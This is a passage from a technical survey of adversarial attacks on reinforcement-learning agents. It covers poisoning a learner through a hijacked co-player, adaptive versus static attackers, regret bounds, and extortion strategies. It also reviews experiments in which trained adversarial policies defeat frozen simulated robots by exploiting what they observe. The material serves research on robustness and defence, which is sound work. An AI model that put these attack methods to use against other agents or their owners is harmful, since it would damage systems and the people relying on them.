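An attack can also change the original policy if it becomes part of the co-player's training data. *Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Mohammadi, Nöther and colleagues, 2023) studies an attacker who controls one agent and tries to make the other, which is still learning, adopt a particular policy.

In the simplest example, the learner earns 1 for matching the other agent's action, a or b, and a smaller reward r for doing nothing. The other agent normally plays a, so the learner should learn to play a too. To make the learner do nothing, the attacker has to make both actions earn less than r on average. The best way is to have the other agent play each action half the time, which works only if r is greater than 0.5. If the attacker controlled only 20 per cent of the other agent's actions, that agent would still play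 a at least 80 per cent of the time, and r would have to exceed 0.8.

Attacks of this kind are therefore not always possible. Mohammadi and colleagues also prove that deciding whether an attacker can force a given policy is NP-hard, so no efficient general method exists to check this unless P = NP. Their model keeps the default policy of the attacker's agent fixed and penalizes an attack according to how far it departs from that default.

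Now suppose the learner is the hijacked co-player, and its owner retrains it to imitate its own logs. With ε = 0.2, a fifth of the logged actions come from the attacker. The next σ₀ copies them, and the attacker takes over a fifth of the new agent's actions too. If the attack continues unnoticed with the same adversarial policy, that policy accounts for 36 per cent of the co-player's actions after one retraining, 49 per cent after two and 59 per cent after three.

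An owner who detects the attack can discard the affected logs. If the owner trains on rewards instead of imitation, the result again depends on incentives. Training would reinforce the attacker's actions in a competitor, which benefits when the victim fails, while a teammate would learn to avoid those actions because they reduce its reward.

### Small changes add to the attack budget

Many co-players are people, and they change with practice. *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (2024) gives human-facing systems as an example of a setting where the Markov decision process changes in response to the deployed policy. The static model may still be defensible if people usually change only a little, and we can calculate how much a small change matters.

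*Total variation distance* is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. If a wrestler steps aside 20 per cent of the time instead of 10 per cent, the distance between its old and new policies in that state is 0.1. Suppose that σ₀ moves by at most δ in every state. With probability ε, the attacker picks the action and may do something completely different from the old σ₀. With probability 1 − ε, the new σ₀ picks it and differs by at most δ. The total distance from the old policy is therefore at most

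ε + (1 − ε)δ

With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, this is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.145. In terms of this distance, an attacker who controls one step in 20 then counts almost the same as one who controls one in seven. Liu and colleagues' value bound depends only on the distance, so it still holds with 0.145 in place of ε, but it allows nearly three times as much damage.

| Attack budget ε | δ = 0 | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 1 |
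|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.145 | 0.525 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.28 | 0.6 | 1 |

The competitor that moved from rock to scissors had a drift of δ = 1, so it was as far from its old policy as it would have been under full control. Drift matters most relative to the attack when the attack budget is small. Even with no attacker, δ = 0.1 leaves a distance of 0.1 from the old policy.

Training the victim for a budget of 0.145 would not fully solve the problem, because drift can produce behaviour that an attacker with this budget cannot. If the wrestler originally steps aside 10 per cent of the time, an attacker with ε = 0.145 can only reduce this to 8.55 per cent, since σ₀ still controls the remaining steps. A drift of 0.1 can remove the move entirely, and a victim that relied on it could be unprepared. The two kinds of change are equivalent only when σ₀ always picks the same action in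 a given state.

*Imitating Opponent to Win* (2022) examines the reverse problem, in which an attacker trains against victim policies that differ from the real one. If those policies stay within a small distance d of the real policy, the attacker's worst-case result changes on the order of √d. If they can be arbitrary, the training can fail completely. In the paper's rock-paper-scissors example, the trained attacker's win rate falls to zero when the victim switches to scissors.

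These calculations help only if someone can put a limit on δ. To do that, the defender would have to compare the co-player's behaviour in each state before and after the hardened victim's release. The limit must also hold in rare states, where there may be few observations.

### Why the convergence proof no longer applies

If σ₀ depends on π, each training step changes the averaged game on which the proof of Liu and colleagues rests. The direction of improvement changes as well. When the co-player adapts smoothly, a small change in π has two effects:

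total effect = direct effect with σ₀ fixed + (1 − ε) × effect of the resulting change in σ₀

The defence computes only the direct effect. In the shared-payoff game, leaving out the co-player's response hides the better policy, although even a defender who accounted for it would have trouble getting there by small steps. Let x be the probability that the victim plays A, and suppose that the teammate always plays its best response to x. With ε = 0.2, the victim's worst-case value is

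- 0.18 + 0.42x if x is above 9/29, or about 0.31
- 0.72 − 1.32x if x is below it

The value falls from 0.6 at A to 0.31, then rises to 0.72 at B. Always playing A is therefore a local maximum but not a global one. Gradient domination rules out such maxima when σ₀ is fixed.

*Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang, 2025) proves a weaker version for environments that respond smoothly to the learner's policy. In this version, a policy that no small change can improve may still fall short of the best one. The possible shortfall grows with the number of states and the strength of the environment's response. It disappears if the learner also receives a bonus for acting randomly that is large enough relative to that strength.

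This condition is very hard to meet in long tasks. With 100 states, four actions and γ = 0.99, the formula requires the transition probabilities to change by less than about a hundred-billionth as much as the policy does, even with an arbitrarily large bonus. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so learning may work well even when it isn't met. But the proof would not cover the teammate above, which jumps from A to B when x crosses 0.31. The model also has a single learner and no attacker.

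Chen and Huang's algorithm estimates the total effect by trying slightly different policies and measuring the results in the environment each one brings about, which avoids the mistake of holding the environment fixed. A defender using this approach might have to release many trial versions of the victim and wait for real co-players to adapt to each, unless a simulator can reproduce how they adapt.

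### Counting the history as part of the state

A co-player that learns can still be treated as following one fixed policy if the state includes everything that has happened so far. Given the same starting weights, update rule and experience, it produces the same action probabilities, so the averaged game is well defined again. Weis and colleagues define their agents' policies this way, on the full history of play.

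The reply is correct as a matter of definition, but it greatly increases the number of states. A round of rock-paper-scissors has nine possible outcomes, so ten rounds have about 3.5 billion possible histories. The prisoner's dilemma has four outcomes per round, but its 100 rounds produce more than 10^60 histories. The training time in Liu and colleagues' theorem is polynomial in the number of states, which doesn't help when that number grows exponentially with the length of play.

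If every episode starts with an empty history, every longer history has a starting probability of zero. The mismatch coefficient is then infinite, and the theorem gives no finite training time. A simulator could start episodes with invented histories, but it would have to spread them over a vast number of possible histories.

Simple co-players require tracking much less history. *From Player to Master* (2026), which trains language-model agents to learn about opponents during play, includes rock-paper-scissors opponents that follow preset sequences, react to the previous round or use patterns spanning several rounds. For an opponent that reacts only to the previous round, nine extra states are enough. The history approach is practical when the defender knows that a short summary captures everything the co-player reacts to.

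The defender also has to know the learning rule, which may belong to a rival. Sriraman and colleagues describe this difficulty in two methods for influencing a learning partner, LOLA and M-FOS. LOLA needs a model of how the partner learns. M-FOS does not, but it must play the same partner repeatedly and reset the partner's learning several times. A defender can do this with its own copy of an agent, but can hardly do it with a human driver or a rival's trading program.

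If the co-player learns between episodes, the whole series of bouts becomes one long episode. At RoboSumo's discount factor of 0.995, a reward ten bouts later has a weight of about 10^−11, so any harm from slow learning would barely affect the calculation. Raising the discount factor would fix this, but it would also loosen the bounds and lengthen the guaranteed training time.

### Training for full control

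A defender can avoid the question by setting ε = 1, because the mixture then no longer includes the original policy. If the victim's policy is frozen and depends only on the current state, the resulting guarantee also covers co-players with memory, because the best response to such a victim does not require memory.

In competitive games, the performance lost by training for full control can be acceptable. In rock-paper-scissors, this training leads to an equal mixture of the three moves, which guarantees an expected payoff of 0 but gives up the 0.6 that playing paper would earn against a fixed σ₀. In the RoboSumo tests of Liu and colleagues, training for full control reduced performance only slightly against weaker attacks.

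Cooperation suffers more. In the shared-payoff game, the victim trained for ε = 1 plays A with probability 9/29 and B otherwise, which earns it 0.31 whatever the co-player does. This protects it from a saboteur, but it also earns only 0.31 with a perfectly helpful teammate, although the two could earn 1 together.

Sometimes even this much protection is impossible. Gleave and colleagues point out that in collaborative games such as driving, the optimal policy itself may be exploitable, so they limit their study to zero-sum games. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* gives a small example in which the victim loses 1 whenever its partner plays action E, whatever the victim does. An unrestricted adversary always plays E, so all the victim's policies do equally badly and it can't learn anything useful.

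The paper solves this by allowing only *rational* adversaries, meaning those whose policy is a best response to at least one policy the victim might play. This excludes E. If the victim always plays the same action, the adversary can still exploit it by choosing a different one, so the victim learns to play its two actions with equal probability and secures an expected reward of 0.5.

This restriction alone is too generous for a security problem, since a real hijacker can play E. It is more reasonable for σ₀, because a teammate's owner normally wants the team to succeed. A defender could therefore assume that σ₀ is rational but not fixed, and leave the attacker unrestricted. With ε = 0.2, the equal mixture in the paper's example would then guarantee 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, compared with −1 under full control.

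The restriction makes no difference in zero-sum games, as the paper notes, so the guarantee in rock-paper-scissors stays at 0. It also changes nothing in the shared-payoff game. A is a best response to A and B is a best response to B, so a rational teammate may still play either one, and the victim can guarantee only 0.31. To do better, the defender needs evidence about how the teammate responds to the victim's choices.

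## Theory of adaptive opponents: when they do more harm than the best static one

If the victim follows a fixed stationary policy, and the attacker knows that policy and sees the whole state, no adaptive attack does more damage than the best stationary one. Training the victim for full control covers co-players with memory only because memory gives them no advantage under these conditions. Adaptation can matter when any of the conditions fails. How much it matters depends on whether the co-player's objective is to harm the victim or to earn reward for itself.

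### When memory is useless to the attacker

Let w(s) be the lowest value that a stationary attack with full control of the co-player can force on the victim from state s. It satisfies

w(s) = min over b of [r_π(s, b) + γ × sum over s′ of P_π(s′ | s, b) × w(s′)]

where r_π and P_π are the victim's reward and the transition probabilities, averaged over the victim's fixed action probabilities. Now let the co-player choose its action by any rule at all, including one that uses everything that has happened so far. The action it picks can't make the bracket smaller than w(s), because w(s) is already the minimum. The same is true at every later step, so no amount of history pushes the victim's value below w(s). A co-player that always picks the minimizing action for the current state reaches w(s) exactly, and it needs neither memory nor randomness.

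In the ring, stepping aside therefore works as well on a frozen victim's tenth approach to the edge as on its first.

In some cases, the best attack appears non-stationary only because the state omits information the attacker needs. A RoboSumo bout ends after 500 steps, so the best attack may depend on how many steps remain. An attacker allowed to intervene on five steps of its choice has to track how many interventions it has left. Adding the number of remaining steps or interventions to the state makes the best attack stationary.

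*Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) proves the corresponding result for an attacker who can change the environment's state or the victim's observation, action or reward, instead of controlling a co-player. The proof splits each time step into four stages, one for each kind of change, so that the attacker faces an ordinary MDP. The best attack is therefore deterministic and stationary, and standard algorithms find it in polynomial time if the rewards take finitely many values.

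In one example, the victim has 20 moves to cross a 10-by-10 grid with lava in some cells. It earns 1 for each step at the goal and loses 20 each time it enters lava. Without an attack, the best policy earns 3. The attacker can interfere only in two unmonitored areas, but the optimal attack on the victim's actions lowers the total to −160, and the optimal attack on its observations lowers it to −100.

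### Unknown victims and victims with memory

An adaptive attacker can do more harm than a stationary one when neither knows the victim's policy in advance. Suppose a victim plays the same move in all 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors, and the attacker doesn't know which. A stationary attacker can do no better on average than guess, so the victim's expected total is 0. An adaptive attacker can learn the move from the first round and win the other 99.

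A co-player that learns still does less damage than the best stationary attack, since one that happened to play the right move from the start would win all 100 rounds. A worst-case guarantee already covers an attacker that guesses right. Learning therefore lets an attacker approach the static worst case but not exceed it, and only a defender who was counting on secrecy does worse than expected.

Secrecy can also fail, less obviously, if the victim's owner picks one of several policies at random and keeps it for a whole match. Suppose the owner loads an "always rock", "always paper" or "always scissors" agent with equal probability. The victim then averages 0 against every stationary attack, but the adaptive attacker still wins 99 rounds. The draw persists through the match, so it works like a hidden memory. Drawing a new move in every round would remove the attacker's advantage.

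Ordinary memory can make the gap just as wide. Take a victim that always plays the move that would have beaten the co-player's previous one. If the co-player plays rock, paper and scissors with fixed probabilities r, p and q, the victim averages

r² + p² + q² − (rp + pq + qr)

per round, which is never negative. The best stationary attack therefore holds this victim to 0. But a co-player that remembers its own last move can win every round by cycling through rock, scissors and paper. After rock, the victim plays paper and loses to scissors. After scissors, it plays rock and loses to paper, and so on. The victim's average falls from 0 to −1, which is the worst possible result.

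McMahan and colleagues, like Garrido-Merchán, handle victims with memory by adding that memory to the state, which makes the best attack stationary again. An attacker that reacts only to the visible state may miss the best attack on a recurrent victim. History also helps an attacker that sees only part of the state, because past observations are evidence about the hidden part.

### Zero regret and a heavy loss

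Researchers usually judge a victim that learns during the attack by its *regret*, the gap between the reward it received and the reward the best fixed policy would have received. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2024) shows that regret, as usually defined, can leave out nearly all the damage an adaptive opponent does.

They consider a game repeated over T episodes. The learner uses policy π_t in episode t, and the opponent answers with σ_t = f_t(π_1, …, π_t), which can depend on every policy the learner has used so far, including the current one. Ordinary regret, also called external regret, is

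max over π of the sum over t of [V(π, σ_t) − V(π_t, σ_t)]

It asks how a different policy would have done against the same opponent behaviour. Policy regret instead lets the opponent react to the alternative:

max over π of the sum over t of [V(π, f_t(π, …, π)) − V(π_t, σ_t)]

Suppose a learner has two policies, A and B, and starts with A with probability 0.6. The opponent reacts only to the learner's first policy. If the learner starts with A, the opponent makes it earn 0 in every episode, whatever it does later. If it starts with B, it earns 1 in every episode. After 1,000 episodes, a learner that started with A has an ordinary regret of zero, because every other policy would also have earned nothing against the behaviour it faced. Its policy regret is 1,000, because it would have earned 1,000 by starting with B. Since the learner starts with A with probability 0.6, its expected policy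 regret is 600.

Nguyen-Tang and Arora prove that for any learner, some game and some adaptive opponent make policy regret grow in proportion to T. The opponent in their proof punishes the policy that the learner is most likely to choose first. Spreading the first choice over many policies doesn't help, since an opponent could instead reward only the least likely one.

This opponent does not push the learner's reward below the static worst case, because an opponent that was hostile from the start would also have held it to 0. The additional harm is a lost opportunity, which a defender who cares only about the lowest possible value can ignore. But if the co-player would have behaved well towards a different victim, releasing the wrong version first can be a mistake that no later retraining corrects.

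Ordinary regret can also make a good strategy look bad. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two players who both use *tit-for-tat* in the iterated prisoner's dilemma. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Both players earn 0.6 per round, compared with 0.2 if they always defect. Yet tit-for-tat has high ordinary regret, because the calculation assumes that a player could have defected while its partner went on cooperating. If both players minimize ordinary regret, their average play converges to mutual defection and they earn 0.2.

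### Which opponents a learner can cope with

The opponent that never forgets the first policy is an extreme case, but Nguyen-Tang and Arora prove that a short memory isn't enough to make learning possible. In their second result, the opponent ignores the learner completely but may switch between a small set of policies from one episode to the next. The learner doesn't know which policy it is facing, and in the worst case it has to find one good sequence of actions among exponentially many.

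The bound grows like √(T(SA/L)^L), where T is the number of episodes, L is the number of opponent policies, A is the number of learner actions and S sets the size of the game. With S = L = 20 and two actions, it is about √(1,000,000 × T). Ignoring constants, the learner needs about 100 million episodes before its average shortfall drops to 0.1 per episode. This opponent does not adapt to the victim, so even a co-player that changes independently of the victim can make learning impractical.

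The next restriction is that the opponent must keep the same rule for responding to the learner. Nguyen-Tang and Arora call such an opponent stationary, although its policy can still change whenever the learner's does. Even if the opponent also reacts only to the learner's current policy, it can respond so that the learner gets a reward only for using one particular policy. The learner may then have to try every policy to find it. With five states, ten steps and two actions, there are 2^50 deterministic policies, or about 10^15.

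Learning becomes feasible if similar policies get similar responses. Nguyen-Tang and Arora call an opponent *consistent* if its behaviour at each state and step depends only on what the learner's recent policies do at that state and step. The learner can then work out the response separately for each state and step. In the example with 10^15 policies, it needs to learn only 10 × 5 × 2 = 100 sets of response probabilities.

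Against consistent opponents with bounded memory, their algorithms achieve policy regret that grows like √T over T episodes. The average shortfall per episode therefore shrinks like 1/√T, so 100 times as many episodes cut it to a tenth. If the opponent remembers several episodes, the learner has to keep each new policy long enough for the older ones to drop out of the opponent's memory. In this case, the regret bound also gets worse when some situations are rare. If the rarest reachable situation comes up once in 10,000 episodes, the bound's main term is 100 times larger than if that situation came up in every episode. The algorithms search the whole set of policies, so these results bound the data needed but not the computation.

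Nguyen-Tang and Arora argue that consistency is natural for an opponent that pursues its own interests, rather than a merely malicious one. The result is therefore more relevant to the co-player's original owner than to an attacker, who can choose to be inconsistent. The condition is hard to meet even for a self-interested opponent. A wrestler who knows that the victim charges at the edge has a reason to lure it there from the centre. The wrestler's best move at the centre then depends on what the victim does at the edge, and consistency rules out that dependence.

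*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) assumes smoothness instead of consistency and lets both players see only part of the state. Smoothness means that a small change in the learner's policy, measured by what the opponent could infer from its own observations, causes only a proportionally small change in the opponent's response. The paper also assumes that the learner's observations over a few steps reveal enough about the hidden state.

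Under these conditions, policy regret again grows like √T, up to logarithmic factors. The algorithm keeps one policy for a block of episodes, doubles the maximum length with each new block, and ends a block early if the data are inconsistent with its model of the game. Because the algorithm rarely changes policy, an opponent with a memory of m episodes adds only a term proportional to m log T to the regret.

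Arora also proves that, in general, no algorithm can keep regret growing more slowly than √T, even against a fixed opponent without memory. So when an opponent responds smoothly, its adaptation doesn't change how fast regret must grow with the number of episodes, though the learner still has to learn the response rule. Opponents that respond abruptly, such as the combination lock or the teammate in the shared-payoff game, are the difficult cases.

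Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues study repeated games without a changing environment, but they compare the learner with alternative strategies that can react to history. They prove that low regret is impossible in general unless the alternative strategy changes slowly and both that strategy and the opponents have imperfect memories.

A memory is imperfect in this sense only if the influence of older rounds fades. Limiting the number of remembered rounds does not ensure this, because a player that remembers only the last round can encode an earlier event in its current move, read that move back in the next round and encode it again, preserving the information indefinitely. The formal condition is that, if the last L rounds are held fixed, changing everything before them must leave each action with at least 1 − c^(L+1) times its original probability, where c is a constant below 1.

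One of their efficient algorithms, which targets a weaker form of this regret, requires c to be at most 1/8 in a two-player game. This is a strict condition. If L = 0, no change in the history may reduce the probability of any action by more than an eighth, so the opponent can barely react. Tit-for-tat is far from meeting this condition, because its probability of cooperating jumps between 0 and 1. Another of their algorithms allows stronger reactions, but the opponent must give every action a positive probability, have a bounded memory and change its strategy slowly.

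### Extortion in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

A co-player that remembers only the previous round can exploit a partner that adapts. *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (Press and Dyson, 2012) shows that some strategies fix a linear relation between the two players' long-run scores, whatever the other player does. An *extortionate* strategy uses this to take a larger share of the gains from cooperation.

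Suppose two cooperators serve two years in prison each per round, and two defectors serve four. If only one player defects, that player goes free and the other serves five years. Call the extortioner X and the partner Y, and count the years each saves compared with the four years for mutual defection. X can enforce a three-to-one split of the savings with these probabilities:

| Last round | X saves | Y saves | X's saving minus 3 × Y's | Probability that X cooperates next |
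|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2 | 2 | −4 | 1 − 4/26 = 11/13 |
| Only X cooperated | −1 | 4 | −13 | 1 − 13/26 = 1/2 |
| Only Y cooperated | 4 | −1 | 7 | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In every row, the change in X's cooperation from one round to the next (from 1 or 0 to the new probability) is the fourth column divided by 26. Over a long game these changes must average zero, because X's rate of cooperation can't rise or fall forever. The fourth column must therefore average zero too, so X's average saving is three times Y's.

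Y can increase its own saving only by increasing X's by three times as much, so its best response is to always cooperate. The Aperiodical, a mathematics site, gives the resulting sentences as about 1.3 years per round for X and 3.1 for Y, which are savings of 2.7 and 0.9 years, in the required three-to-one ratio. If both players use the strategy, they end up defecting constantly and serve four years each.

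Press and Dyson conclude that an evolving player, which moves towards whatever raises its own score, does best by giving in to extortion. Opponent-shaping methods such as LOLA use learning instead of a formula to gain a similar kind of influence.

Always defecting would harm Y more than extortion does, because Y would then serve at least four years per round. An attacker who only wants to hurt Y should therefore use this static strategy. Extortion is attractive to a co-player that wants a short sentence for itself, but it works only because Y adapts. If Y cooperated unconditionally, X would do better by always defecting and going free.

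*Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012) argues that extortion is unstable because extortioners do badly against each other. Recognizing each other would help them only briefly, because opposing strategies would evolve to counteract the recognition. Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, compared 195 strategies in thousands of computer tournaments and found none that did well across diverse settings.

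### Steering a learner that has no regret

Many learning algorithms guarantee that their average ordinary regret goes to zero. In *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) ask how much a player, the *optimizer*, can gain by knowing that its opponent uses such an algorithm.

The benchmark is the *Stackelberg value*, the most the optimizer can earn if it commits to a mixture of actions in advance and the learner then plays a best response. Under mild conditions, the optimizer can always get arbitrarily close to this value per round. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) points out that playing the same mixture in every round is enough. The Stackelberg value is therefore what a static co-player can achieve, and any earnings above it come from changing behaviour over time.

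Deng and colleagues construct a game in which the optimizer gets more. Each cell in the table lists the optimizer's payoff first and the learner's second, and 0.01 stands for a very small bonus.

| | Learner plays Left | Learner plays Mid | Learner plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimizer plays Top | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Optimizer plays Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The Stackelberg value is 0. The optimizer benefits when it plays Bottom and the learner plays Right, but if the optimizer plays Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best response is Mid, and the optimizer loses 2.

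Now suppose the learner always plays the action with the best total payoff so far, and the optimizer plays Top for 500 rounds, then Bottom for 500. Over the first half, Left would have earned the learner 5 in total, Mid −500 and Right 0, so the learner has been playing Left. Once the optimizer switches to Bottom, Left loses its lead within about five rounds. Mid now earns 1 per round but starts from −500, so it catches up with Right only at the very end. The learner plays Right for nearly all of the second half, and the optimizer earns about 990 over the 1,000 rounds.

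The optimizer plans the halfway switch in advance, so it doesn't need to observe the learner. This strategy works against every *mean-based* learner, meaning one that rarely plays an action whose total past payoff is clearly lower than another action's. Common algorithms such as multiplicative weights and EXP3 are mean-based.

The learner ends with a total of about 0, the same as it would earn at the Stackelberg equilibrium, and no single action would have earned it more over the whole game. But it would have earned about 495 more if it had played Mid in every round in which it played Right. *Swap regret* measures this kind of loss, which is how much more the learner would have earned by replacing one action with another every time it used the first. Deng and colleagues prove that if the learner has no swap regret, the optimizer can't earn more than the Stackelberg value per round in the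 long run. The same limit applies to every no-regret learner that has only two actions.

They also prove it for constant-sum games, which include zero-sum games. This case matters most for an attacker who only wants the victim to fail. The frequencies of the optimizer's actions over all rounds define a single mixture. A no-regret learner earns almost as much as its best response to that mixture would, and by definition that best response earns at least the value of the game. So in a repeated zero-sum game, however the attacker adapts, it can't hold a no-regret victim's long-run average payoff below the value of the game, though it may still do damage early on.

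The guarantee is harder to obtain in environments with changing states. The opponent that secretly switches between policies does not react to the learner, so ordinary regret and policy regret are the same against it, and making them small can take exponentially many episodes.

*Playing against no-regret players* (2022) shows that additional learners can reduce the optimizer's payoff, giving an example with two learners in which the optimizer earns strictly less than the Stackelberg value per round. The optimizer can still guarantee the value of a variant of the Stackelberg game in which the learners may coordinate their responses in a correlated equilibrium.

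### Who commits first

An attacker can study a victim's policy after its release, so McMahan and colleagues model defence as a *Stackelberg game* in which the victim commits first and the attacker then plays a best response. The victim should choose the policy with the highest value against a best response, assuming that an attacker with several best responses picks the one that is worst for the victim. Preparing for one known attack is risky even if the attacker has announced it, because the announcement could be meant to lure the victim into a policy that serves the attacker.

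In the grid example, the defended victim passes through the narrow gap between the two unmonitored areas and still earns 3, so robustness does not reduce its reward.

In general, the defence problem is much harder than the attack problem. If the attacker can alter the victim's observations, finding even an approximately optimal defence is NP-hard, and it remains so when both sides are restricted to memoryless policies. The proof allows the attacker only one way to alter each observation, which leaves the victim to act well on incomplete information about the state. That is already NP-hard without a strategic opponent.

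The problem becomes tractable if the victim sees the true state and the attacker cannot falsify it. McMahan and colleagues show that an optimal stationary defence can be found in polynomial time when the attacker is purely hostile and rewards take finitely many values. For tasks with a fixed number of steps, they extend this to attackers with any goal. The algorithm works backwards from the last step, computing the attacker's best response to each victim action and choosing the action that leaves the victim best off.

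This method relies on the attacker seeing the victim's action before it moves, so the victim gains nothing from acting randomly. In a Markov game, the co-player usually moves at the same time as the victim. This is why choosing rock, paper or scissors with equal probability is safe, whereas a co-player that saw each move before answering would win every round. A defence calculated for simultaneous moves could therefore fail against a co-player with much faster reactions.

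When the co-player has its own goals, committing first can help the victim if its owner correctly predicts the co-player's response, as with the move to B in the shared-payoff game.

*Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) uses the term *Stackelberg regret* for how far a player falls short of the Stackelberg value over repeated play. *Meta-Learning in Games* (2022) notes that a defender facing a sequence of attackers cannot, in general, make this regret small without prior knowledge of them. Its analysis assumes that every attacker belongs to one of a limited number of types.

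## Experiments that freeze the victim and train the attacker

Gleave and colleagues set the pattern for training an attacker against a frozen victim, with work they released in 2019 and presented at ICLR in 2020.

### Opponents that win from the floor

The victims were simulated robots whose weights Bansal and colleagues had published with *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*. They play four two-player games:

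- In Kick and Defend, a humanoid kicker takes a penalty against a humanoid goalkeeper.
- In You Shall Not Pass, a runner tries to cross a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it.
- In Sumo Humans and Sumo Ants, two humanoids or two four-legged robots wrestle in a ring.

Each robot observes its own joints and contact forces, and the positions of its opponent's joints. The victims had trained by self-play against randomly chosen older versions of their opponents for between 680 million and 1.36 billion time steps. The attacker trained for 20 million time steps, 1.5 to 2.9 per cent of the victims' total, which took about eight hours on four processor cores. It could play against the victim without limit but had no access to the weights of the victim's network. It was rewarded only at the end of each episode, based on whether it had won.

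An ordinary blocker stopped the runner in 47 per cent of games, while the attacker stopped it in 86 per cent. The attacker never stood up but lay contorted on the floor, and the runner fell over without touching it. In Kick and Defend the attacker also stayed on the ground, and it beat the typical victim more often than ordinary opponents did.

In the sumo game, a wrestler that falls over loses at once, so the attacker learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell in 88 per cent of bouts while trying to tackle it. The attacker won only 62 and 45 per cent of bouts against two other victims, less than the best ordinary opponents did. The researchers had also changed a rule in a way that helps this kind of attack, so that a robot that fell before any contact lost instead of getting a draw.

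The attack did poorly in Sumo Ants. Gleave and colleagues suggest that this was because the attacker could influence fewer of the victim's observations. The victim observes 15 numbers for an ant's joint positions and 24 for a humanoid's. But ants and humanoids also differ in how they move and balance, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the number of observations.

### Blinding the runner

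The victims played against one opponent that moved at random and another that did not move, to test whether they were simply bad at handling anything unfamiliar. These opponents won 30 to 50 per cent of games in Kick and Defend, but less than 1 per cent in You Shall Not Pass and the sumo games. In most cases, then, the attacker's behaviour had to be specifically harmful to the victim.

Another experiment hid the attacker from the victim, a runner, by replacing the opponent's position in the runner's observations with a constant, typical value. The blinded runner did worse against an ordinary blocker but beat the attacker in 99 per cent of games, so the attacker had been winning through what the runner saw. The attacker also produced activity in the victims' networks that was even less typical of normal play than the activity a random opponent produced, which fits this explanation.

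| Runner in You Shall Not Pass | Ordinary blocker wins | First attacker wins | New attacker trained against this runner wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 47% | 86% | |
| Blinded | 78% | 1% | Not tested |
| Retrained against both opponents | 57% | About 10% | At least as often as the first attacker beat the original |

No runner in the table is best against every opponent. This is a problem for self-play, which works well when an agent that beats its earlier versions is also stronger in general.

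### Retraining the runner and attacking again

The last row of the table comes from a test of the obvious defence, retraining the victim against the attacker. *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning* (Gleave, 2020) reports that the runner trained for another 20 million time steps, with half its episodes against the attacker and half against an ordinary blocker. The attacker's win rate fell to about 10 per cent. A second runner, retrained against the attacker alone, became equally resistant but lost its ability to play against the ordinary blocker.

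The researchers then froze each retrained runner and repeated the attack. The new attackers won at least as often as the first one had, and they could also beat the original runner. They used a different method, lying on the ground and tripping the runner. Gleave regards this as progress, because the attacker now has to interfere physically instead of confusing the runner. His view is plausible, but the runner still lost most of its games.

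### How long the freeze would last

Gleave and colleagues justify freezing the victim on the grounds that retraining can introduce new faults. The experiment partly supports this. Retraining the runner fixed one fault but, in one version, ruined its ordinary play, which is the kind of failure validation is meant to catch.

The training budgets suggest how long the victim might stay frozen. The defender's retraining took 20 million time steps, the same as the attack. If training were the only delay, an owner who had found the attack could counter it about as fast as the attacker had produced it. In a safety-critical product, the owner must also validate the new version to catch new faults, and the attack keeps working until validation is finished.

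An attacker also needs 20 million steps of practice, which it is unlikely to get with a physical car or robot. It would need a copy of the victim or a good simulator, which seems more feasible for a product on sale than for a system that a company keeps private.

The victims with recurrent networks, in the sumo games and Kick and Defend, could have used their memory to react during an episode, but several still lost. Self-play against normal opponents had apparently not taught them to use that memory against such an attacker.

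### A victim that changes while the attacker trains

The bound of order √d in *Imitating Opponent to Win* applies when the victims in the attacker's training differ slightly from the real victim. The paper's main method adds an imitator, a network that learns to copy the victim and predicts its next action. The attacker receives this prediction along with the state.

The distance d is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, in the state where it is largest. The paper uses ε for this limit, which is unrelated to the attack budget. In full, the theorem states that the value of the best attack changes by at most

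γ × √(2 ln 2) × R × √d / (1 − γ)²

where R is the largest difference between the two agents' rewards in a single step. The bound shrinks slowly, because d has to fall to a quarter of its size to halve it.

The bound is also very loose. Suppose γ = 0.99 and the wrestler at the edge of the ring charges 81 per cent of the time instead of 80. The distance is about 0.00046, and the bound allows the value to change by about 249R. But no two values in this game can differ by more than 200R, so the bound is already uninformative after a change of one percentage point.

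The theorem compares the best attack on one victim with the best attack on a nearby victim, so it covers an attacker who retrains after the victim changes. The same reasoning extends to an attacker who keeps using the best attack on the original victim. If B is the bound above, changing the victim alters the value of any given attack by at most B. The old attack may lose up to B, and the best new attack may gain up to B, so the old one falls short of the new one by at most 2B.

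For large changes, the paper gives only a rock-paper-scissors illustration, not an experiment. The best attack wins every round before and after the victim switches from rock to scissors, so the quantity in the theorem does not change. The entire loss comes from still using the attack that beat rock.

In the paper's experiments, the victim stays fixed while the attacker trains. The researchers later retrained the victims and tested them against the strongest attacker. In Kick and Defend, the original victim won 10 per cent of games against it. A victim retrained against the attack of Gleave and colleagues won 31 per cent, and one retrained against the strongest attacker won 91 per cent. Retraining against a weaker attack therefore gave limited protection against a stronger one. The researchers did not then retrain the attacker, so the 91 per cent measures resistance only to an attacker the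 victim had already trained against.

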